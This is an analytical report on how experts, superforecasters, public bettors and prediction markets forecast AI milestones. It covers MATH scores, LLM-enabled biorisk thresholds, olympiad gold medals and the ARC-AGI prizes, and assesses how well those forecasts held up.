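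The rules owed much of their success to the mix of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Benchmarks with scores near zero fit neither description. In mid-June 2022 the best published score on MATH had not moved for over a year, so a no-change rule and a simple trend rule would both have predicted about 7% for 2024. Even in October, the no-change rule would have predicted 50.3%, about 44 points below the score at the end of 2024, while the experts' median was about 15 points below it. A good record across the 38 questions is therefore no reason to trust either rule on a test that models have only begun to solve.

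Accuracy on these questions was also not associated with any particular view of long-term risk, the connection the organizers had hoped to examine. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Biological risk and a threshold already reached

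Participants in a later study by the institute also underestimated the pace of AI progress, for a somewhat different reason. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

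Most of the experts expected AI to reach that threshold in 2030 or later. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which released the study on July 1, 2025, a model had already crossed it early that year. Part of the condition for the higher risk estimate had therefore been met before the estimate was published.

*AI and biological risk* reports a related result for OpenAI's o3 model, which outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions within their own specialties, though beating most individuals is easier than matching a strong team.

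The threshold counts as a near-zero start because it was a pass-or-fail goal that no model was known to have met. But the survey and the result came so close together that the experts' error was largely about what models could already do. Someone who thinks a milestone is five years away when models have almost reached it may reason well about the pace of progress but not know the current score. The superforecasters who missed Minerva made a similar mistake. Biologists have little reason to follow each new model, so the people best placed to judge a danger may have an outdated idea of how close it is.

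### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began asking a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for forecasts every month. The panel includes 339 experts, among them highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. For most numerical questions they give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the answers show both how unsure each person is and how much people disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement contributed about equally to the total variation in the forecasts.

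One of the panel's best-known figures is 23%, the average expert's estimate of the percentage of panelists who would say, in 2030, that the world most closely resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of such a world. It changed its wording after readers objected that an expert would give the same answer whether certain that 23% of panelists would choose the scenario or only making a fair guess. Similarly, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote isn't giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

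At least two of the panel's questions began near zero and had a clear enough outcome by late 2026 to judge.

**Hard programming problems.** LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming tasks. When the panel considered it, its hard section had 15 problems, and the top four models had each solved one, for a score of about 7%. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, experts forecast the best score on the hard section. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, or roughly two problems and five.

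Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the outcome will now be at least 33%, even if later sets of problems prove harder. A model had reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early, and had scored more than double the 2026 forecast before that year began.

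The test had only 15 problems, though, so a model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about one time in twenty. A reader of the institute's post added that the four earlier models had together solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 brought that total to five, so the field as a whole had advanced less than a rise from one to five suggests. Both points weaken the case that experts misjudged the underlying pace of progress. They do less to excuse the forecast, because the question was about the best score by any model, and a forecaster should allow for one of many models getting lucky on a short test.

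Not everyone on the panel expected slow progress. A quarter of the superforecasters put the best score for 2030 at 60% or higher.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved problems the Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one of the other six or substantially help to do so. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. A quarter of experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

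A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was found with AI in November 2026. The median forecast of 60% was therefore on the right side of 50%, and it scores reasonably well on the question as worded. It looks worse when timing is considered. If the experts had thought success equally likely in each remaining year until 2040, their forecast would have implied only about a 7% chance of success in the first 14 months. They probably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, which would make the implied figure even lower.

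Like any question with a distant deadline, this one could only resolve early as a Yes. Without results from similar questions whose deadlines have passed, an early Yes is weak evidence that experts usually overestimate how long such goals will take.

The outcome is less settled for the panel's February 2026 forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI predicts real events. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which is short of beating them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to earlier claims about the test because the questions resolved so far tended to be short-term and have plenty of data, which gives AI an advantage.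 Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objection is reasonable.

Other panel questions began well above zero and serve only for comparison. In 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If most of those errors were in the official answers, a perfect solver might have scored below 75% on the version the experts had in mind.

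The evaluator METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete reliably, in hours of work for a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that experts expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

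In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected models to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been more cautious than experts on all four AI questions that have resolved. Many superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 since the panel's first survey, and by more on average than the experts had.

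## Public bets on an olympiad gold medal and other first successes

Two people who disagreed about the future of AI had already bet on olympiad gold before it became a question in the 2022 tournament. They chose the question themselves and argued about it in public, so readers can still see how they arrived at their numbers and what they planned to conclude from the result.

### What a gold medal requires

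Each country sends up to six students to the International Mathematical Olympiad. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to answer three problems with written proofs. Experts score each proof from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point, so guessing adds very little to a score. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, and the hard ones are normally problems 3 and 6.

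About half of olympiad contestants get medals and roughly the top 8% get gold, so the cutoff for gold depends on how well the students do. According to Epoch AI, four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and five were needed in the other seven. An AI has its best chance of gold in a year when students struggle with problems that suit computers.

The IMO Grand Challenge, the main public target for AI in 2021, was to build a system that could win gold with proofs a computer can check. Developers had to release the system openly before the first day of the contest.

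### How the two forecasts came about

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated AI progress in November 2021. Christiano thought the future was predictable enough that an early olympiad gold medal should surprise people. Yudkowsky thought it was less predictable, and said he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and olympiad gold in 2024.

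A reader pointed out that Metaculus gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%. He later said he had seen the Metaculus number, thought "lol wut" and doubled it. He also dropped the condition about open release, because he was predicting what AI would be able to do, not what companies would publish.

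Christiano's first reaction was that gold by 2025 was out of reach, and he put it at 4%. He had competed in the olympiad himself in 2008 and was relying on his memory of it. He then went through ten past contests and imagined how a very impressive theorem-proving program would have done in each:

| Christiano's verdict on gold | Olympiads |
| --- | --- |
| Unlikely or probably not possible | 2013, 2014, 2016, 2020 |
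| Tough but possible | 2012, 2017, 2018, 2019 |
| Possible | 2011, 2015 |

This was much more favorable to an AI than he had expected. He had underestimated how often four solutions were enough for gold, and some of the hard problems looked solvable by brute force. Developers would also get one attempt each year and needed only one favorable set of problems, but the program he was imagining did not exist yet. He raised his probability of gold from 4% to 8% and gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

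Christiano doubled his probability from 4% to 8% after looking through old problems, though nothing had happened in AI between the two estimates. If the event occurs, that change adds exactly 1 bit to his logarithmic score, as much as Yudkowsky stood to gain from being right.

In early 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem-proving program that had solved two olympiad problems. Christiano restated both forecasts that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and invited Yudkowsky to revise his. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated his forecast of "at least 16%" as 16%.

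A reader with an olympiad silver medal and experience on the jury of a similar contest thought the gap between Christiano's two numbers was too small. He argued that existing methods could probably already solve most geometry problems, and that some years had several other problems a specialized program could grind through. In 2015, such a program might have scored 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6. Christiano found this quite plausible, and replied that any mechanical definition of the hardest problem would sometimes pick one that was easy for machines.

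### The stakes in bits

If an AI won gold by 2025, Yudkowsky's forecast would beat Christiano's by log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano's would win by log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. Yudkowsky had more to gain because both men thought gold was unlikely and he gave it the higher probability.

Christiano at first used these numbers to suggest how much an onlooker who had trusted both men equally should trust each of them after the result. If an AI won gold, the onlooker should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Otherwise, they should give Christiano about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. One reader objected that these ratios were far too strong, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and proposed about 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, and moved his version to a footnote.

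The reader had a point. Yudkowsky could expect to gain only 0.05 bits if the true chance of gold was 16%, and Christiano only 0.04 if it was 8%. It would take about twenty independent bets like this one to give whichever man had the better probabilities an expected advantage of one bit. Another reader suggested looking for a more informative bet, on an event that one of them thought likely and the other unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years to which he gave 75% and Christiano 25%.

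Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and still could not solve the hardest problems, he would raise both probabilities by less. He gave about a 20% chance to a bronze or silver medal, which would not surprise him and would not count for Yudkowsky.

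### The market from 2022 to July 2025

A founder of Manifold, a prediction market site that mostly uses play money, opened a market on the bet in February 2022. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The known prices are scattered, but they show large swings:

| Date | Event | Price of Yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
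| February 2022 | One trader sells the price down | 58%, then 40% |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind announces a silver-level score | 69% |
| Around January 2025 | New reasoning models appear | 85% |
| February 2025 | Traders buy Yes | 91% |
| Shortly before the July 2025 olympiad | No system has yet reached gold | 45% |
| July 19, 2025 | OpenAI announces a gold-level score | 93% |

The first prices were several times higher than either bettor's probability, but they are weak evidence that the early traders had foresight. One person moved the price by 18 points and complained that the bet would mostly lock up money for years. In a small market with a distant deadline, traders have little reason to correct a price they think is wrong.

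The silver-level result came from two specialized systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad for 28 points, one short of gold:

| 2024 problem | Subject | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Algebra and number theory | Solved by AlphaProof |
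| 3 | Combinatorics | Not solved |
| 4 | Geometry | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Not solved |
| 6 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof |

AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 in 2024 did not count as the event Christiano had given a 4% chance, though very few students solved that problem. His definition usually meant problem 6, but it switched to problem 3 when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were in 2024. AlphaProof also took up to three days on some problems, far beyond the time limit. According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof solved problem 6 by repeatedly applying the given condition in a long case-by-case analysis that no mathematician would want to read. Christiano had written the exception two years earlier because he worried that a nominally hard problem might be solvable this way.

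The fall from 91% to 45% in the first half of 2025 is harder to explain. Ambiguous wording was probably part of the reason. Yudkowsky had spoken of a capability existing by the end of 2025 and Christiano of an AI built before the olympiad, and traders argued at length about which counted. In early 2025 Christiano said he would judge only by that year's olympiad, which left a single attempt. Each month without a gold-level system also made success in July look less likely.

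In late March, researchers reported that leading language models had earned less than 5% on the 2025 US olympiad, which is similar in format and difficulty to the International Math Olympiad. One trader quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* thought this should make enthusiasts on the site much less confident. Others replied that the market wasn't limited to language models. Less than four months later, two language models reached the gold cutoff. Anyone who sold because of the US olympiad scores had made the same mistake as the forecasters who saw 7% on MATH, but we can't tell from the price how many people did.

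The label "Resolved N/A, Dec 9" on some copies of the market's page refers to a separate version that paid out in cash prizes. According to a reply in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the site had opened the cash version "in haste", with rules that were not good enough. The label was already there months before the 2025 olympiad, while the play-money market was still trading, so it has no bearing on who won the bet.

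### The gold-level scores and the terms of the bet

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 of 42 points, the cutoff for gold. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model. Both systems worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limits. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) adds that 26 of the 630 contestants scored above 35, and that OpenAI's model gave no answer to problem 6.

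Shortly before the olympiad, Christiano had posted the rule by which he would "concede or claim victory". He would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15 had solved enough problems completely to earn gold. He also set out several further conditions:

- The system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours.
- It could generate many candidate proofs, but had to choose one to submit.
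- A company could not run a hundred versions and report only the one that succeeded.
- Developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems. He would give them the benefit of the doubt if the attempt came within a week of the olympiad.
- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

Google's result fits this rule well, since the olympiad's own graders marked the proofs and the company said the model had kept to the time limit. OpenAI's result also fits, though the company hired three former medalists to grade the proofs. By Christiano's stated terms, Yudkowsky won the bet and the 1 bit. Yudkowsky had written beforehand that he expected the two of them to work out, from their own points of view, how the debate had settled, and that he hoped they would publish enough detail for the market to use.

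Terence Tao, a mathematician who won olympiad gold as a child, warned against simply comparing these scores with the students'. A team that gets more time, rewritten questions or a leader who picks the best of six attempts could go from missing bronze to reliably winning gold. A lab can also withdraw quietly if its system does badly. He declined to comment on any result whose method the developers had not disclosed in advance. These are good reasons not to rank the systems against each other or against the students. They matter less for the bet, because Christiano's rule already excluded most of the practices on Tao's list, and because the question was whether any system could win gold, so other systems' undisclosed failures would not change the answer.

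Other people who had asked almost the same question got a different answer:

- *ai wins math olympiad in 2025* was a real-money market with about $1 million in trades. Its rules relied on the IMO Grand Challenge and a separate prize for AI mathematics, and neither recognized these systems as winners. Traders were paying 99.9 cents on the dollar for No.
- *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on July 29, because people outside the labs could not use either model before the contest.

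Yudkowsky would have lost if he had accepted the Grand Challenge as written, but he noticed its open-release condition in the same conversation and excluded it. The Metaculus crowd's 8% and median of 2039 were for the stricter event that included this condition, so they look somewhat worse than they were. One reader suspected in 2021 that most of the site's forecasters had never noticed the condition.

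### Was 8% a bad forecast?

Christiano assessed his 8% forecast before the 2025 result was known. He called it a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He also mentioned adverse selection, since Yudkowsky had chosen the one he disagreed with most from Christiano's many predictions. Christiano had probably also kept the final figure low because he wanted to stay consistent with his first, more extreme statements. But he did not think these biases were the main explanation. He wrote that public progress in AI mathematics over the four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which is roughly consistent with an 8% forecast.

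His account of how gold might happen was only partly right. He had imagined a traditional theorem-prover winning in a year when 28 points were enough, by solving the two easiest problems along with geometry, inequalities and certain kinds of equations. This described the 2024 result well, which missed gold by a point. He had thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard and unusual combinatorics problems. A language model won gold in 2025, but it did not solve the one hard combinatorics problem. He had given only a 4% chance to the hardest problem being solved, a forecast he thought better expressed his view, and that problem went unsolved.

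Greg Burnham of Epoch AI made several predictions shortly before the 2025 olympiad. He gave a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold if Google released its results, mostly by grinding through the problems. Google released no score for AlphaProof, so nobody can check that forecast. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and only a 5% chance that one would produce a creative proof or solve problem 3 or 6. Both gold-level language models solved problem 3. Burnham had followed the subject closely and seen models improve all spring, but he still expected the language models to be further behind.

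Burnham nevertheless argued in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals said little about progress. He used difficulty ratings by the coach of the American team, on a scale where 50 means "brutal":

| 2025 problem | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by the two models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
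| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five in this table. AlphaProof solved problem 6 from 2024, which was rated 40, and in May 2025 Google reported that a Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad. The one other problem at the 2025 olympiad was so difficult that failing at it ruled out very little. Both labs' models would therefore have scored 35 whether they were much better than AlphaProof or no better. The 2025 olympiad was only the second since 2000 in which five of the six problems were rated 25 or lower.

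Burnham also read the proofs and found little that looked new. Problem 3 can be solved by repeatedly trying the obvious next step, such as substituting prime numbers into the given condition, and the models solved it the same way the students did. On problem 1, a person can see from the picture that removing one line along the edge leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this. On problem 6, no language model found the correct answer, though finding it is easier than proving it.

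The models' reliability impressed him. Each had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no program can check automatically. Publicly available models were not far behind, at least when they had many tries. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 in one of four attempts and got substantial partial credit on two others. For each attempt, the model generated 32 proofs and chose the best.

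Burnham's argument weakens the case that 2025 brought a sudden new ability, but it is a weaker defence of the low forecasts from 2021. An easy paper raises the cutoff because more students do well. Gold in 2025 required full marks on all five problems, whereas 29 points had been enough the year before, so a system that could solve most medium problems but made an occasional slip would have missed gold. The abilities that made 2025 look routine had all appeared since Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts. The median crowd forecast for the date of a gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 in July 2024.

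### Perfect scores in 2026

AI models took one more year to solve the hardest problem. On July 22, 2026, Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote had earned full marks. The next day, ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) carried a news agency report that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote's Chinese name) had scored 100% at the olympiad in Shanghai.

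A perfect score includes the hardest problem, however one defines it. Christiano's 4% forecast was therefore right about its deadline, but the event happened at the next olympiad. The unsolved problem 6 of 2025 is also limited evidence that problems requiring real creativity will stay beyond AI once it can solve routine ones. If the 2026 problems were of ordinary difficulty, AI overcame that barrier in about a year.

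### Other bets on the same medal

In 2023, a user of the forum LessWrong bet Michael Vassar $500 that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2026. Vassar is a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their terms resembled those of the Metaculus question, which counts only the most recent olympiad, but also allowed systems that were not openly released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. After the silver-level result in 2024, the user thought he would very likely win, and the July 2025 scores met the terms as he had described them.

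People discussing this bet argued mostly about what a win would mean. The user thought that once AI could beat people at mathematics, humans would have no fundamental advantage left. Another reader answered that machines have often turned out not to need general intelligence for skills that seem to require it in people. Christiano thought olympiad problems were easier than research, but not much easier, and that a thousand to ten thousand times more computing power, along with suitable training data, might be enough to get from a gold medal to transformative research. On this view, a first success at the olympiad would mainly be evidence about what would follow some years later.

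In April 2022, Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on MATH, and Tamay Besiroglu offered a broader bet against people who expected very rapid progress. The bet used a list of milestones with deadlines of 2026 and 2030. The list included olympiad gold, more than 90% on MATH without a calculator, more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, an AI training run on hardware worth $1 billion, and a robot that could load and unload dishes at close to human speed. At the time, the best published MATH score was still 6.9% and no AI had won an olympiad medal.

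One reader who worked with robots answered the list item by item. He predicted that AI would neither reach the MATH threshold nor win olympiad gold by 2026, or even by 2030. He said MATH would need significant improvements in algorithms, much as the benchmark's creators had written a year earlier. He was also doubtful about MMLU, the dishwashing robot and competitive programming. OpenAI's o1 passed the MATH threshold in September 2024. The gold-level scores came ten months later, although they might not count under a strict reading of the offer, which referred to the Grand Challenge. The reader declined to bet money, so his answers don't show how confident he was.

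### A victory declared too early

In the bets so far, the people who were wrong had mostly expected too little progress. The blogger Scott Alexander overestimated it for a while, on a bet that he eventually won. In June 2022 he bet a reader that within three years an image generator could follow prompts that combine several objects in a particular arrangement. One prompt asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Image generators at the time tended to leave out objects or attach them to the wrong character.

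The bet used five such prompts, with ten images allowed for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was right. That September, three months into the three-year bet, he announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers pointed out that many of the details were wrong, and he withdrew the claim. He declared victory again in mid-2025, using newer models that followed the prompts much better.

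This bet is easy to misread because it required only one success in ten, so a model with a near-zero score on single attempts could have won it. If a model gets each of the five scenes right only once in fifteen tries, its chance of at least one good image in ten is 1 − (14/15)¹⁰, or about 50%, and its chance of passing at least three of the five prompts is also about 50%. Alexander's first announcement was premature even by this lenient standard, because he judged the borderline pictures himself and wanted them to count. Christiano guarded against the same problem by publishing detailed conditions before the olympiad, when he could not yet know whom they would favor.

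### Mathematics papers by 2030

Besiroglu bet against rapid progress in 2022, but in 2025 he bet on it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet him that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, on its own and for about what human experts would cost. Litt gave him 3 to 1 odds, so Litt comes out ahead on average only if the chance that AI will be able to do this is below 25%.

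Litt called the gold-level scores that July immensely impressive but warned against reading too much into them. Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on a problem, while he had recently solved one he had been thinking about since 2017. He still thought many of the obstacles to AI doing mathematical research would probably be overcome within his career. By early 2026, with four years of the bet still to run, he expected to lose it.

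## Prediction markets and forecasts on the ARC prizes

In the olympiad markets, traders betting on the same medal won or lost depending on whether their market's rules required developers to release the winning system. This problem is worse for the ARC prizes. A winning entry has to run cheaply and offline, and its developers have to publish the code, so the highest-scoring systems were ineligible to win for two years.

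The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has not seen before. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize, a yearly contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Their foundation released harder versions of the test in March 2025 and March 2026.

### The puzzles and the prize rules

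In the first two versions, a puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, each with an input and an output. The same unstated rule links every pair, and the solver has to work it out and apply it to a new input. For instance, each input might contain several blue shapes, and its output only the largest one, colored red. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colors, and a solver gets two attempts at each output grid. One wrong cell makes an attempt wrong, so guessing scores close to zero.

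For 2025, ARC Prize offered a Grand Prize of $700,000 on these conditions:

- The system scores at least 85% on a private set of puzzles.
- It runs without internet access, which excludes GPT, Claude and every other model that a company keeps on its own servers.
- It finishes within 12 hours on four modest graphics processors. ARC Prize values this computing at about $50, and one run covers 240 hidden puzzles, so the budget is about 20 cents a puzzle.
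- The developers publish their code before they learn their final score.

The foundation also keeps a public leaderboard for commercial models, which can use the internet and far more computing power. Their scores come from a second hidden set, called semi-private, and do not count toward the prize.

Under the 2025 rules, claiming the prize required a score of 85%, so a consistent forecaster could not consider a claim more likely than a model reaching 85%, and could reasonably consider it much less likely. For a claim to succeed, either the company with the best model had to release it for free in a form that ran on cheap hardware, or someone else had to match it with an open model before the contest closed. The organizers also had to keep using the same test. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance that some model would reach 85% by a deadline, and a one in three chance that, if one did, a contest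 team would also do so by then, should have given the claim a 30% chance.

### Version 1 and the o3 result

The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, which drew 1,430 teams, according to ARC Prize (2024). These scores were well above zero, but nobody had met the prize's 85% condition, so forecasts about the prize itself count as forecasts of a first success. The people making them had much more information than the MATH forecasters of 2021.

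One method behind the rise was test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from a puzzle's own examples before it answers. A trader buying Yes at 54% on Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* cited a November 2024 paper on the method. In that paper, a small language model reached 53% on public puzzles with test-time training, and 61.9% when this was combined with other methods, about the average human score.

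The price was 49% on December 16, 2024, after about 200 people had traded. Some of the optimism was weakly reasoned. When the score was still around 30%, someone asked one optimist why it should reach 85%. The optimist replied, "Vibes based for the most part," and added that the tasks looked easy, that hundreds of billions of dollars were going into AI, and that beating the benchmark would bring prestige. Another trader pointed out that the prize did not allow closed models, although a team could train an open model on a closed model's answers.

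ARC Prize wrote in its 2024 review that scores on the public leaderboard had until then been surprisingly close to those in the contest, even though leaderboard entrants could use leading commercial models and about a thousand times the computing budget. In mid-December, a trader therefore had some reason to treat the two questions as nearly the same.

OpenAI announced o3 a few days later. A preview version scored between about 75% and 88% on version 1, depending on how much computing it used. The top of that range was above the prize threshold, but the result did not count toward the prize because o3 was closed and ran on OpenAI's servers.

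Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already set up a Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, for people who wanted to bet on models without the contest's restrictions. It allowed closed models but limited the cost to roughly $10,000 a run. The market narrowly resolved No for 2024. One trader noted that an efficient run had reached 83% on the public puzzles, and another that o3 had passed 85% but cost well over the limit. Traders who bet No because they thought language models couldn't solve the puzzles therefore won even though they were wrong about the models.

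The December result was also easy to read too much into. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the model scored 53% on version 1 at its medium setting, slightly below the best contest entry of 2024. The preview had used a great deal of computing, more than ordinary users or contest teams could.

Nobody claimed the version 1 prize. In March 2025 ARC Prize replaced the contest puzzles with version 2, which one Manifold trader called unfair to people who had worked hard on the old ones. The market's creator had promised to keep the original 85% threshold whatever the organizers did, but there was hardly any way to reach it once the version 1 contest had ended. A later Manifold listing showed a 9% chance that someone would claim the version 1 prize by the end of 2025.

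The 49% price gets a Brier score of 0.24, almost the same as a 50% forecast would get. It would be harsh to call it an over-reading, because the traders in effect predicted neither outcome. They also had to account for the chance that the organizers would change the test, which has nothing to do with AI progress.

### Forecasts of the 2025 contest

Version 2 was much harder for models. In April 2025, o3 scored about 3% on it at the medium setting. Human test-takers averaged 60%, and each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts.

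Manifold's traders predicted the winning score of the 2025 contest in *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, as did users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, in *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025). Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) was instead about the top score on the contest's live leaderboard on August 31, two months before the contest ended.

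| Forecast | When people made it | Forecasters | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold | During 2025, exact date unknown | 29 | Average of 41.5% |
| Metaculus | May 26 to August 1 | 124 | Median of 24%, with a middle half from 22% to 27% |
| Good Judgment Open | July 18 to November 4 | 17 | 54% chance of a score from 20% to 30% |

The winning entry scored 24.03%, below what Manifold's traders had expected. Their median forecast was about 37%, and their average was higher because they gave some weight to very high scores. The result fell at roughly the 13th percentile of their forecast. They gave only a 0.2% chance to a winning score below 10%, which suggests that contest entries had already passed that level and that the traders were extrapolating from earlier gains.

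Good Judgment Open's crowd did better, putting more than half its probability on the right range. But this was its final forecast, made at the end of the contest, when people could see the live leaderboard. According to ARC Prize, the top score on that leaderboard was at one point 27.08%, by a team called Giotto.ai. The forecast had 17 participants, who could already see most of the answer, so it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

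The leaderboard still required careful reading, because live scores came from the semi-private puzzles and final scores from the private ones. The ARChitects, who finished second, scored 16.94% on the leaderboard and 16.53% in the final ranking. MindsAI fell from 15.42% to 12.64%, and Guillermo Barbadillo from 11.94% to 6.53%. Giotto.ai was not among the five prizewinners.

The Metaculus forecast is harder to judge because it depends on when Giotto.ai reached 27.08%. If it did so by the end of August, the result was just above the middle half of the crowd's forecasts. If the score came later, the median forecast may have been very close.

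None of the three forecasts was clearly made while every version 2 score was near zero. They show how people extrapolated a trend in contest scores after it had started, and one of the three groups extrapolated it too far.

### Commercial models pull ahead

Commercial models improved much faster than contest entries in 2025. The first four results below are from Knoop's review of the year, ARC Prize (2025). The last result is from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) and is for the public puzzles, which are easier to prepare for.

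| System | Score on version 2 | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVARC, the contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with software from the startup Poetiq | 54% | about $30 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | 75% | under $8 |

Poetiq's software used what Knoop calls a refinement loop, in which the model proposes a solution, the software checks it against the puzzle's examples, and the model tries again with that feedback. The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points, at nearly forty times the cost. At $30 a puzzle, it would have exceeded the contest's $50 budget for 240 puzzles on the second one.

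From April to early December 2025, the best of these verified scores rose from about 3% to 54%. This multiplied the odds of a right answer by nearly forty, a much bigger jump than Minerva's on MATH. A forecaster who extrapolated in April from the slow early progress on version 1 would have missed almost all of this rise.

A question listed beside Manifold's contest market may show traders making that mistake. The question was whether the top score on version 2 would reach 50% in 2025, and traders put the chance at 16%. If the question covered every kind of system, they underestimated commercial models while overestimating contest entries. If it covered only the contest, 16% was a reasonable estimate for something that did not happen. In the contest market, scores of 50% or more had a combined chance of about 25%, so either the two questions meant different things or traders had not taken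 the profit available from the gap.

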